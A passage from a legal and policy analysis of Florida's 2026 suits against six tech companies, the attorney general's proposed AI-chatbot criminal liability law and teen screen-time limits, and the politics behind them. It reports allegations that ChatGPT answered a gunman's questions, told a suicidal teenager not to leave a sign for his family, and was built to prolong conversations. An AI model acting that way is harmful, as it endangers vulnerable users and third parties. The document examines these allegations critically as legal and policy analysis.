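The conduct is just as loosely defined. WFTV's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* described chatbots that "facilitate or commit" crimes in Florida. The man accused of killing two University of South Florida students allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbors could hear a gunshot. Answering the first question might count as helping with a crime, but a novelist or a worried neighbor could ask the second, and a statute would have to specify how prosecutors should treat an answer to it.

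The biggest omission is what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. Uthmeier's office did not specify this or release full legislative language, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Suppose a chatbot tells a future gunman when a student union is busiest. If the law required no fault, the company would be guilty even if the user had hidden the plan completely. If it required actual knowledge, the company would be guilty only if its staff had known of the danger, which would reward companies for not looking at dangerous conversations. A recklessness standard would avoid both results, since prosecutors could rely on warnings the company had ignored.

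A law with no fault requirement would also be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge if courts treat a chatbot's output as speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained.

### The gap in present law

Uthmeier's proposal would apparently treat a chatbot's conduct as the conduct of the company that made it. "A chatbot cannot be charged," he said, but the corporation that designed and trained it can. Florida can already prosecute a corporation, but it generally has to prove the guilty conduct and intent of someone who works there, which is the main obstacle to the criminal investigation of OpenAI.

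Uthmeier acknowledged that you "can't lock up a company behind bars," according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). He said his office was examining how much executives knew and what they intended. That inquiry relies on existing law, under which individuals can go to prison.

The gap is narrower than Uthmeier's remark suggests. Manslaughter by culpable negligence in Florida requires reckless disregard for human life, but not intent to kill. In 1999 Miami prosecutors charged an aircraft maintenance company, SabreTech, with manslaughter and murder over a ValuJet crash that killed 110 people. They dropped those charges in 2001, when the company pleaded no contest to mishandling hazardous material. A similar case against a chatbot company would be harder, because the company's carelessness would have led to deaths only through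 a gunman's deliberate act.

In March 2026 DeSantis signed HB 1159, which increased the penalty for creating AI-generated child sexual abuse material by making it a second-degree felony. The law gives prosecutors a clear charge against the person who makes the images, while the September proposal is directed at the company whose software produced them.

Uthmeier also wants to hold companies responsible for medical advice from chatbots, which he said had caused health problems for people who followed it. He said he would work with the state Board of Medicine on rules against unlicensed practice. Practicing medicine without a license is already a felony in Florida, so the difficulty is again whether a chatbot's answer counts as an act of the company that made it. The rules would also have to distinguish explaining what a drug does from telling a patient to take it.

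### The limits on teenagers' social media use

Uthmeier calls the October proposal the SAFE Screens Act. HB 3 leaves 16- and 17-year-olds alone, but this act would cover everyone from 14 to 17. WFTV's *Florida proposal would limit teens’ social media use to two hours* (2026) and Action News Jax's *Safe Screens Act* (2026) reported these limits:

- no access to social media apps overnight, starting at 11 p.m.;
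- no more than two hours of social media a day;
- no more than 60 hours a month;
- no cosmetic filters, autoplay or infinite scrolling;
- no AI chatbot features that simulate emotional or sexual companionship.

The 60-hour monthly limit adds very little to the two-hour daily one. Two hours a day comes to 60 hours in a 30-day month and 62 in a 31-day month, so the monthly limit would reduce a teenager's time by at most two hours a month. It would matter more if parents could lift the daily limit but not the monthly one.

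The two-hour daily limit would be difficult to enforce if it covered all platforms together. A teenager who spent an hour on TikTok and an hour on Instagram would have reached it, but neither company would know about the other's hour. The companies would have to share data about minors, or the phone's operating system would have to keep count. If each app had its own two-hour limit, a teenager could switch apps, which was Meta's complaint about limits that apply to one company.

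Uthmeier says the act would give parents more control. That depends on whether parents could change the limits, as they can under the multistate settlement with Meta. If the limits were fixed, a parent who wants to let a 17-year-old message friends after 11 p.m. would have less control than with no rule at all.

### The figure of 1,000 cases

State law enforcement had tied more than 1,000 child predator cases directly to online chat rooms, according to *Florida AG proposes overnight quiet mode and strict limits* (Gay, 2026), published on the day of the October announcement. No start date, list of platforms or definition of a "case" had emerged by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the number covers arrests, investigations or convictions, or whether it includes stings in which an officer posed as a child.

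Other state figures from 2026 count arrests since Uthmeier took office in February 2025, but descriptions of them vary.

| Date | Number | Description |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | More than 1,400 | People arrested on charges related to child sexual abuse material |
| June 2 | Over 1,600 | Child predators and human traffickers arrested |
| August 13 | Over 2,000 | Child predators arrested |

The March description comes from WKMG (2026). WOGX's *Predator takedown* described the same 1,400 arrests as being for child exploitation on social media, which is different because someone can download illegal images without contacting a child or using a chat room. The June count is in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Announces Historic Human Trafficking Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Talcott (2026), in *Over 2,000 child predators arrested in Florida since last year,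 AG announces*, reported the August figure, but Harpster (2026), in *Attorney general announces 2,000th child sexual abuse material arrest*, described the arrests more narrowly.

Taken at face value, the counts imply about 200 arrests in the 12 weeks to June 2 and about 400 in the next 10 weeks. Arrests may have surged, but the state may also have changed what it counted. The 1,000 chat cases could be about half of the 2,000 arrests or come from a separate tally covering a longer period.

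Even a well-documented figure would support only part of the SAFE Screens Act. A predator can contact a child at 4 p.m., within the two-hour limit, and turning off infinite scrolling would not prevent that. Limits on messages from adult strangers would address these cases much more directly. The overnight block might help somewhat if many of the conversations take place while parents are asleep.

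### What happened to earlier bills

Uthmeier said in September that several lawmakers were interested in his chatbot proposal. Unless someone calls a special session, the legislature cannot consider it until March 2027. Its record on AI in 2026, even with the governor pushing for a law, gives him little reason for confidence.

DeSantis introduced what he called an AI Bill of Rights in December 2025, and Senator Tom Leek, a Republican from Ormond Beach, filed it as SB 482 (WUSF, 2025). It would have barred companion chatbots, which imitate an emotional relationship, from talking to minors without a parent's consent, and required chatbots to remind users that they are not human. The first committee to consider it approved it unanimously, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay.

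The bill stalled in the House. Representative Alex Rizo, the Republican who sponsored the House version, said, "My AI bill is not going to be heard," according to Tampa Bay 28. Rizo said the Speaker thought the state did not really need it, apart from some possible changes for students. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) shows that Senator Jason Brodeur reintroduced the AI Bill of Rights as SB 2-D for a special session in April. As of early December, there was no sign that it had become law.

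Narrower bills also failed. SB 1344 would have required operators of companion chatbots to verify users' ages and treated violations as deceptive and unfair trade practices. It died in committee on March 13 (Florida Senate, *SB 1344*, 2026). HB 659, a related House bill by Representative Christine Hunschofsky, died in a subcommittee the same day (Florida Senate, 2026). According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, one companion-chatbot bill would have linked each minor's account to a parent's and set civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, the same maximum as HB 3.

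These bills relied on civil penalties and parental consent. Uthmeier's September proposal goes further, so lawmakers who thought the milder bills unnecessary may be hard to persuade. However, DeSantis and the House Speaker, who disagreed about AI in 2026, will both have left those positions by March 2027.

The technology trade groups and civil-liberties organizations that opposed HB 3 had not published a detailed response to either proposal that had emerged by early December. Their objections to HB 3 would apply more strongly to a law that restricts 17-year-olds and requires companies to find out which users are under 18. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit, has taken a middle position. In testimony to Florida senators about age checks in app stores, FOSI (2026) supported strict limits on how companies use age data but wanted companies and users to have several ways to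 check ages.

Uthmeier could also face opposition from some of his natural allies. Tina Descovich, a founder of the parents' group Moms for Liberty, supported a 2026 bill on app stores because it gave parents tools. In *Florida advances parental rights with SB 1722*, she said she opposed proposals that would sideline parents, so she might object to a two-hour limit that parents could not change.

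### Federal limits on state AI laws

President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation shortly before Leek filed SB 482. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, but it cannot override a Florida statute. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The order also told officials not to propose overriding state laws that protect children, which makes the companion-chatbot ban somewhat easier to defend politically. The September proposal benefits less from this exception because it would cover crimes by adult users.

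A bill in Congress, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act), creates the opposite problem. It includes a section on chatbots. An amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would prohibit chatbots from making certain statements, require disclosures and company policies, and define how those rules affect state laws. In May 2026, Hawaiʻi and three other states led a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general against the bill, according to the Hawaiʻi Department of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Lopez Leads Coalition Opposing KIDS Act* (2026). The coalition warned that the bill would broadly override state laws on chatbots, social media and gaming platforms, according to *Attorney General Mayes Joins Coalition Opposing KIDS Act* from the Arizona Attorney General's Office.

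If the coalition is right, the KIDS Act would threaten most of the SAFE Screens Act. It would be less of a threat to the September proposal for a criminal law about chatbots and violence, but that proposal could still conflict with a broader federal AI law like the one the White House recommended in March. Florida could reduce that risk by writing a general rule about companies whose products help people commit crimes, without mentioning AI, but it would then have to explain why the rule did not also apply to makers of cars and phones.

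### How courts have treated similar limits

The ban on autoplay and infinite scrolling has the best legal support in Florida. In 2024, a federal judge blocked a Utah law that disabled those features for minors, mainly because the judge thought it singled out social speech and was therefore content-based. The Eleventh Circuit rejected that reasoning when it found HB 3 content-neutral. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit let California enforce most of its restrictions on personalized feeds for minors, though it blocked a rule on visible like counts.

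The daily limit is legally weaker. Virginia passed a one-hour limit for children under 16, starting in January 2026, unless a parent gives permission, according to the Washington Examiner's *Virginia to crack down on youth social media and classroom cellphone use*. Florida's limit would be two hours for children under 18. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned in part that children could still use platforms without addictive features, but a time limit would apply to everything a teenager reads or posts, including news and politics. If the act also removes autoplay and infinite scrolling, the state will have to explain why more than two hours on the safer version is still too much. It could point to notifications and personalized feeds, which are not on the reported list of disabled features.

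The overnight block is stricter than most similar laws. New York and Illinois have passed limits on overnight notifications that are due to take effect in 2027 and 2028, Newsweek reported, but teenagers could still open the apps. California's notification rules were less strict too, but a federal judge blocked them in December 2024, partly because they didn't cover similar notifications from other kinds of apps.

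Florida's constitution could also be a problem. In *State v. J.P.* (2004), the Florida Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to protect minors' rights and struck down juvenile curfews in Tampa and Pinellas Park. A challenger would cite the decision, although those ordinances kept children off the streets and punished them for violations, which is much more intrusive than an app that stops working at 11 p.m.

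The ban on companion chatbots would cover both simulated sexual companionship and simulated emotional companionship. States have wide power to keep sexual material from minors, so the sexual part would probably survive a court challenge if the legislature defines it carefully. The emotional part is harder to defend because it depends on what the chatbot says and could cover a program that comforts a grieving teenager. The parental-consent rule in the AI Bill of Rights would have been less restrictive.

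### What the proposals would add to the lawsuits

Neither law would help much in cases over past conduct. The US Constitution bars states from punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time, so prosecutors could not use the September proposal to charge OpenAI over the 2025 Florida State shooting. The proposal would affect what chatbot companies do next, and prosecutors could use it in future cases without finding an employee who meant to help with a crime.

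The SAFE Screens Act would make future civil cases much simpler. The state could rely on a company's own logs showing that a 15-year-old had used an app for three hours, rather than having to prove that a practice was unfair or deceptive. The act would also give judges a clear statutory standard to apply, which the state's request for similar limits on Meta lacks.

Until then, the companies may be able to use the proposals in their defense. Meta can argue that Uthmeier would not need a new law to impose a two-hour limit if FDUTPA already allowed a judge to order one. The state can answer that legislatures often spell out what a general law already covers, and that a judge may order a remedy for one company's violations without setting a rule for the whole industry. Courts usually give little weight to bills that have not passed, so Meta's argument is unlikely to decide the case.

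## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the state's suits against the six companies, using the Pasco County case for Meta. For Roblox, Discord and OpenAI, the last column gives the defense each company has used in similar cases or seems most likely to use.

| Company | Legal claims | Main evidence | Order the state wants | Chief defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | HB 3, FDUTPA | Account data, test accounts | Follow HB 3's age limits and stop misleading parents | First Amendment |
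| TikTok | HB 3, FDUTPA, public nuisance | Internal documents, test accounts | Follow HB 3, stop misleading parents and end the nuisance | HB 3 is vague and violates the First Amendment |
| Meta | FDUTPA | Internal research | Keep out children under 14, verify ages, limit teenagers' time and end third-party ads to minors | Section 230 |
| Roblox | FDUTPA | Test accounts, criminal cases | Verify ages, limit adults' contact with children and screen games | Section 230 |
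| Discord | Negligence, deceptive practices, public nuisance | Criminal cases, safety claims | No details reported by early December 2026 | Section 230 |
| OpenAI | FDUTPA, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance | Chat logs | Bar minors, limit data collection and safety claims, and halt new models without independent safeguards | First Amendment |

### The shared argument

The state accuses all six companies of misleading parents about their products. It alleges that Roblox "deceived parents about the safety of its platform," according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Sues Roblox for Misrepresenting Platform’s Safety* (2025). The state began investigating Discord on a similar suspicion, that the company was exposing children to predators while "portraying itself as safe for young users," according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Subpoenas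 Discord Over Child Safety Concerns*.

The state's full argument is that a company told parents its product was safe, knew it wasn't, and designed it to hold children's attention. The state can win without proving all of this, because a false assurance can violate FDUTPA even if the company believed it. The company's knowledge mainly affects penalties, and the design allegations mainly support claims that a practice was unfair.

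Knowledge matters most to the fraud count against OpenAI, because fraud in Florida ordinarily requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges only that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. Proof that the company should have known would be enough for penalties under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), but probably not for fraud.

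The argument fits TikTok best. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, a TikTok executive said the product has compulsive use "baked into it," and company documents linked such use to anxiety and to loss of memory and empathy. TikTok tested autoplay, found that it made people use the app more, and gave users no way to turn it off. Meanwhile, its chief executive said publicly that the company did not aim to maximize time spent on the app.

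Even in TikTok's case, the documents about compulsive use are weak evidence that the company knew its app-store ratings were wrong, because those ratings concern sex, drugs and profanity. The state needs separate evidence that TikTok knew how often teenagers saw such material.

Holding users' attention matters much less in the Roblox and Discord suits. A child can meet a predator within ten minutes of opening an app, so even an app that bored most children could be dangerous. A better version of the argument against these two companies is that they avoided age checks to sign up more users. That would give them a motive for poor safeguards whether or not their products were addictive.

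The OpenAI suit fits the shared argument where it concerns teenagers, since the company advertised ChatGPT as safe for them and allegedly designed it to prolong conversations. But Allan Brooks and the accused Florida State gunman were adults, and the people shot on campus may never have used ChatGPT, so a false promise to parents does not explain those injuries. The state's allegation that ChatGPT gets facts wrong has even less to do with the shared argument.

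### Three kinds of harm

The suits allege harm from using a product too much, from crimes by other users, and from words the product itself produces. The state has to prove causation differently for each.

Overuse is central to the cases against TikTok and Meta and important in the one against Snap. To prove that a feature such as autoplay harmed children, the state would have to show that the feature made them use the app more and that the extra use hurt them. Companies routinely test how features affect use, so their own records can be excellent evidence of the increase. Proving that the extra use caused harm such as depression is harder, because depression has many causes.

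Suppose 10 of every 100 light users become depressed, compared with 20 of every 100 heavy users. Even if heavy use caused the entire difference, 10 of those 20 heavy users would have become depressed anyway, and no one could tell from these figures which 10. This is a serious problem for a parent suing over one child, but less so for the state, which wants to change the product for everyone and can seek HB 3 penalties without proving any injury.

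Crimes by other users are central to the Roblox and Discord suits and also appear in the Snap suit. In these cases, a conviction or saved messages can show what happened to a particular child. The dispute is over whether the company shares responsibility for a predator's deliberate act. In *Gibson v. Avis Rent-A-Car* (1980), the Florida Supreme Court held that a careless party can remain liable for someone else's later act if it was foreseeable.

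Earlier warnings are therefore important evidence. The state asked Discord for complaints of exploitation, its responses to them and its records of criminal cases involving children, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. The state would also have to show that a missing safeguard would have made a difference. An age check could stop a man who registers as a ten-year-old, but would not by itself stop one who gives his real age on a service that lets adults message children.

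The OpenAI suit is mainly about what ChatGPT itself wrote, though the state also objects to advice from Snap's chatbot. A chat log records both the question and the answer, and no other user wrote the answer. But no one can tell from the log what the person would have done without the answer. ChatGPT's alleged advice to Adam Raine not to leave a sign for his family is stronger evidence of causation than its answers to the accused Florida State gunman, because the advice may have removed a chance for someone to intervene.

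When a chatbot helps someone attack other people, the state has to prove that the chatbot's answer made a difference and that the company should have foreseen the crime. The Florida Attorney General's Office has so far made only general allegations about cause. It calls OpenAI's carelessness "a substantial factor" in the harm and says that ChatGPT's suggestions have led to "several deaths in Florida." At trial, it would have to connect particular answers to particular deaths. The office also alleges that ChatGPT is addictive, so it has to prove all three kinds of harm in the OpenAI suit.

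### How far the HB 3 ruling helps

The Eleventh Circuit's October decision helps Florida most in its cases against Snap and TikTok, because the state is suing both companies under HB 3. Both argue that the law violates the First Amendment, but the court found it probably constitutional.

The ruling also makes very large penalties more plausible. At $50,000 per violation, a $1 billion penalty would require 20,000 unlawful accounts, compared with 100,000 violations under FDUTPA. Uthmeier said TikTok faced "potentially billions in damages," News From The States reported. The state has not shown how many of TikTok's young users had unlawful accounts, but tens of thousands would support that claim.

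When Florida sued, TikTok said it had told users under 14 in the state that it would suspend their accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Sued by Florida for Showing Minors ‘X-Rated’ Posts* (2026). If TikTok did suspend them, the state has less need for an order covering those children, but it can still seek penalties for accounts that TikTok allowed earlier.

The decision helps the state with only part of the order it requested against Meta. It weakens any First Amendment objection to keeping children under 14 off Facebook and Instagram. But the Pasco County suit has no HB 3 count, so the state still has to justify the whole order under FDUTPA, including the limits that go beyond HB 3.

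The appeals court's First Amendment ruling on HB 3 is of little help to the state in its suits against Discord and Roblox. The state does not appear to be suing either company for violating HB 3, and the main obstacle in both cases is Section 230, which the ruling did not address. The ruling helps even less in the OpenAI suit. The judges approved HB 3 partly because it regulates features regardless of what anyone says, whereas the state wants a court to control some of ChatGPT's output.

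### Suing alone

States often sue technology companies separately. Nevada's attorney general, Aaron Ford, has brought separate suits against Discord, TikTok, Snap, Meta, YouTube and the messaging app Kik, according to his office. Florida was more unusual in refusing to settle with Meta when 48 other states did. Uthmeier said Florida would face Meta at trial, Insurance Journal reported.

Florida can choose the court, decide what to demand and keep the whole recovery when it sues alone. It would have to enforce HB 3 without other states in any case, because no other state can enforce a Florida statute. But suing alone also means that Florida has to prove each case itself and has less bargaining power than a large group of states would. Companies could also face conflicting orders about how to run the same app, though that would be a problem more for them than for Florida.

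Florida is acting less independently in these cases than it appears to be. The reference numbers on many of the internal TikTok documents it cites begin with "TT-MS-AG," which probably means TikTok gave them to a group of attorneys general in a multistate investigation. The private law firm working on the Snap case has also handled similar cases for other states.

The strongest argument for Uthmeier's approach is that some companies changed their behavior before any court ordered them to. In April 2026 he publicly invited companies to "Come in, sit down" and work with the state, and threatened those that refused with heavy damages, Fox News reported. Meta had just promised to follow HB 3, and TikTok later said that it had been talking with the state "constructively and in good faith." Florida can't take full credit for national changes such as Roblox's age checks, because the companies also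 faced pressure from other states and private plaintiffs. Account removals in response to HB 3 are much easier to attribute to Florida.

### The choice of counties

The Snap, TikTok, Meta, Roblox and OpenAI cases began in five different counties: Santa Rosa, St. Lucie, Pasco, Baker and Highlands. The state argues that the violations happened in those counties, among other places. It told the court in Highlands County that ChatGPT had thousands of users there. For St. Lucie County, it cited TikTok showing someone an advertisement for a florist in South Hutchinson Island. Popular apps have users everywhere, so similar reasoning would let the state sue in almost any of Florida's 67 counties.

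The state has not publicly explained why it chose these five. It is unlikely to have chosen them for its lawyers' convenience, since those who signed the TikTok complaint work in Fort Lauderdale, Tampa and Orlando. Uthmeier announced that suit in Fort Lauderdale, about 100 miles from the St. Lucie County courthouse. The Snap suit has a clearer local connection because the state cites a predator from Santa Rosa County who used the app.

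The state may have chosen these five counties to find sympathetic judges and jurors. It has demanded juries in both the TikTok and OpenAI cases, and a plaintiff can often predict who will hear a case in a small courthouse because it has few judges. Trump's wins in all five counties in 2024 are weak evidence of this motive, since he carried 61 of Florida's 67 counties and would have won all five in about 62% of random draws. The absence of Florida's largest counties is more noticeable, but it doesn't prove what the state intended.

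Spreading the cases out also affects appeals, because the five counties fall within four of Florida's six appellate districts. Under *Pardo v. State* (1992), a decision by one district court binds trial judges throughout Florida unless another district disagrees. If the first appeals court to rule on Section 230 favored the state, for example, the decision would help the state in every county. After a ruling for the company, the state could seek a different ruling in another district, and a conflict between districts could bring the issue to the Florida Supreme Court.

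A company that objects to the county where it was sued can ask the judge to transfer the case for the convenience of witnesses or in the interest of justice. The out-of-state companies would have a longer drive from the airport to Highlands County than to Miami, but they would struggle to show that it is much less convenient in other ways.

### Private lawyers and their fees

The state has hired private firms for at least three of the suits. Cooper & Kirk, a Washington firm known for representing conservatives, is working on the Snap and TikTok cases. Keller Postman (2026), a Chicago firm, said it was outside counsel in the OpenAI case. The Snap contract is public, but no fee terms for the other two had emerged by early December 2026.

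Cooper & Kirk took the Snap case on contingency, meaning that the firm is paid only if the state recovers money. The main terms are in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Contingency Fee Agreement for Private Attorney Services*, which both sides signed on April 3, 2025, 18 days before the suit:

- The firm pays all the costs, including expert witnesses and travel.
- Its total fee cannot exceed $50 million.
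- If Snap does not pay the fee, the state must.
- The attorney general's office has final authority over the case, including any settlement.
- The office can end the contract on five business days' notice.

The $50 million maximum fee attracted most of the criticism, but the firm would earn that much only if Snap paid about $930 million, close to what New Mexico secured from the far larger Meta. Florida law limits contingency fees to 25% of the first $10 million recovered, 20% of the next $5 million, 15% of the next $5 million, 10% of the next $5 million and 5% of everything above $25 million. If Snap paid $100 million, the largest permitted fee would be $8.5 million.

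Other states also use contingency lawyers. Edelson, a firm that has helped Minnesota and Utah sue TikTok, typically charges 20%, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements*. At that rate, the fee on a $100 million recovery would be $20 million, more than twice Florida's limit.

A more serious concern is that the contract gives Cooper & Kirk a reason to prefer money to better protection for children. The firm's fee depends on the money recovered and excludes the value of any changes to Snapchat. If the state accepted an offer from Snap to remove every child under 14 but pay nothing, the firm would have paid for the whole case and earned no fee. The main safeguard is the attorney general's control over settlement, which works only if the office is willing to overrule its lawyers.

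The choice of firm has also drawn criticism. *An unelected attorney general is handing lucrative contracts to favored law firms*, a newsletter by Florida investigative journalist Garcia, reported that the state awarded the Snap contract without competitive bidding. The DeSantis administration had paid Cooper & Kirk more than $5 million over five years, and one of its partners is a former roommate of the governor. The firm's founder, Charles Cooper, served on Uthmeier's transition team.

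Those connections are documented, but they don't show that Uthmeier chose the firm as a favor. Cooper & Kirk was already pursuing similar claims against Snap for other states, which is a good professional reason to hire it. Florida law ordinarily requires the attorney general to request proposals before signing a contingency contract, but he can skip that step if he determines in writing that it isn't feasible. In July 2025, the Florida Attorney General's Office published a *Request for Proposal for Professional Legal Services* (2025) seeking firms to help with litigation against Roku, the streaming company, so competition was evidently possible in at least one technology case.

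Politics still plays a part when firms bid. The Miami Herald reported that Grady Law, one firm that sought the Roku work, emphasized Tom Grady's experience as a state representative and financial regulator and listed a former House speaker as a reference.

Uthmeier says he needs help from outside firms. His office has about 400 lawyers, and legislators cut its budget by roughly 7%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boies Schiller, Cooper & Kirk Team Up With Republican Florida AG* (2025). He said many firms saved taxpayers money by working at reduced rates or on contingency. That is a reasonable defense of contingency fees in general, since the state would otherwise have to pay for years of litigation it might lose, but it does not explain why a particular firm got a contract without competition.

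### The election and the question of motive

On November 3, 2026, Uthmeier defeated José Javier Rodríguez, a Democratic former state senator and US assistant secretary of labor. *In Palm Beach County, Republican James Uthmeier celebrates victory* (Brutus and Staletovich, 2026) reports that Uthmeier won a four-year term.

Rodríguez had made the outside contracts an issue a year earlier. He told Bloomberg Law that the process was not transparent enough and that "the appearance of conflict" mattered. During the campaign he also promised to investigate Hope Florida, a scandal over a charity linked to the DeSantis administration. *Florida attorney general keeps seat he was appointed to, despite scandal* (Payne, 2026) reports that a grand jury placed Uthmeier at the center of it. The scandal concerns $10 million from a Medicaid settlement, not the technology suits. It is relevant here mainly because,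 as Garcia pointed out, the settlement also began with a politically connected firm working on contingency.

The timing is the best evidence that the election influenced the technology suits. In the eight weeks before the vote, Uthmeier sued Discord, asked for injunctions against Meta and OpenAI, and proposed two new laws. He also sued Netflix, expanding what Rohrer (2026), in *Florida AG Uthmeier just sued Netflix*, called his "push against major tech companies." Uthmeier had never won election to the office, which gave him a clear political reason to seek publicity. Payne described his record as a series of "attention-grabbing moves," including clashes with the NFL and Planned Parenthood.

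Even the court filings seem written partly for the public. The TikTok complaint opens with a footnote calling the document "NSFW," or not safe for work, "much like Tik Tok is not safe for kids." The joke would work just as well at a press conference, though lawyers sometimes write this way to get a judge's attention.

Other facts suggest the motive was not purely electoral. Uthmeier sued Snap 18 months before the vote, and Moody had started the Meta cases before he took office. The OpenAI request came soon after a federal judge returned that case to state court, and the Meta request followed the August settlement. He controlled neither event. Ford, a Democrat, has sued many of the same companies in Nevada, so such claims are not limited to Florida Republicans.

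Uthmeier was not the only attorney general to sue a technology platform while running for office. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Discord four days before his Republican runoff for the US Senate, part of what The Texas Tribune called a "recent flurry" of suits against businesses. Because Paxton was also a candidate, the comparison does little to show that Uthmeier's timing was not politically motivated.

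Uthmeier's supporters describe the same aggressiveness as a strength. Uthmeier explained it by saying, "We are going to swing big. We are going to fight the right fights." Cooper told Bloomberg Law that he and Uthmeier were "mission aligned" on protecting children, though Cooper's firm stands to earn money from the Snap case. Trump endorsed Uthmeier in October 2025.

NetChoice, whose members include several of the companies, objects to the policy more than to the politics. Its lawyer Paul Taske called HB 3 a "censorship regime" and said it makes minors less safe (Waagmeester, 2025, *Attorney general will now 'aggressively enforce' social media ban on minors*). NetChoice has a commercial interest in the outcome, as does Cooper.

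Showing that the attorney general had a political motive would probably not help the companies in court. A judge deciding whether TikTok misled parents has to look at what TikTok said and did, and an attorney general can bring a sound case for selfish reasons. The main exception is retaliation for protected speech. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking Paxton's investigation of a media watchdog because the investigation was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. A technology company would need similar evidence that Florida was punishing it for what it had said.

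Uthmeier's handling of the lawsuits after the election should be more revealing than their timing before it. The cases now need years of document requests, depositions and expert reports, which attract far less attention than announcing a lawsuit. If the office does that work even when it brings no publicity, the suits will look less like campaign material, but one month after the vote was too soon to tell whether it would.
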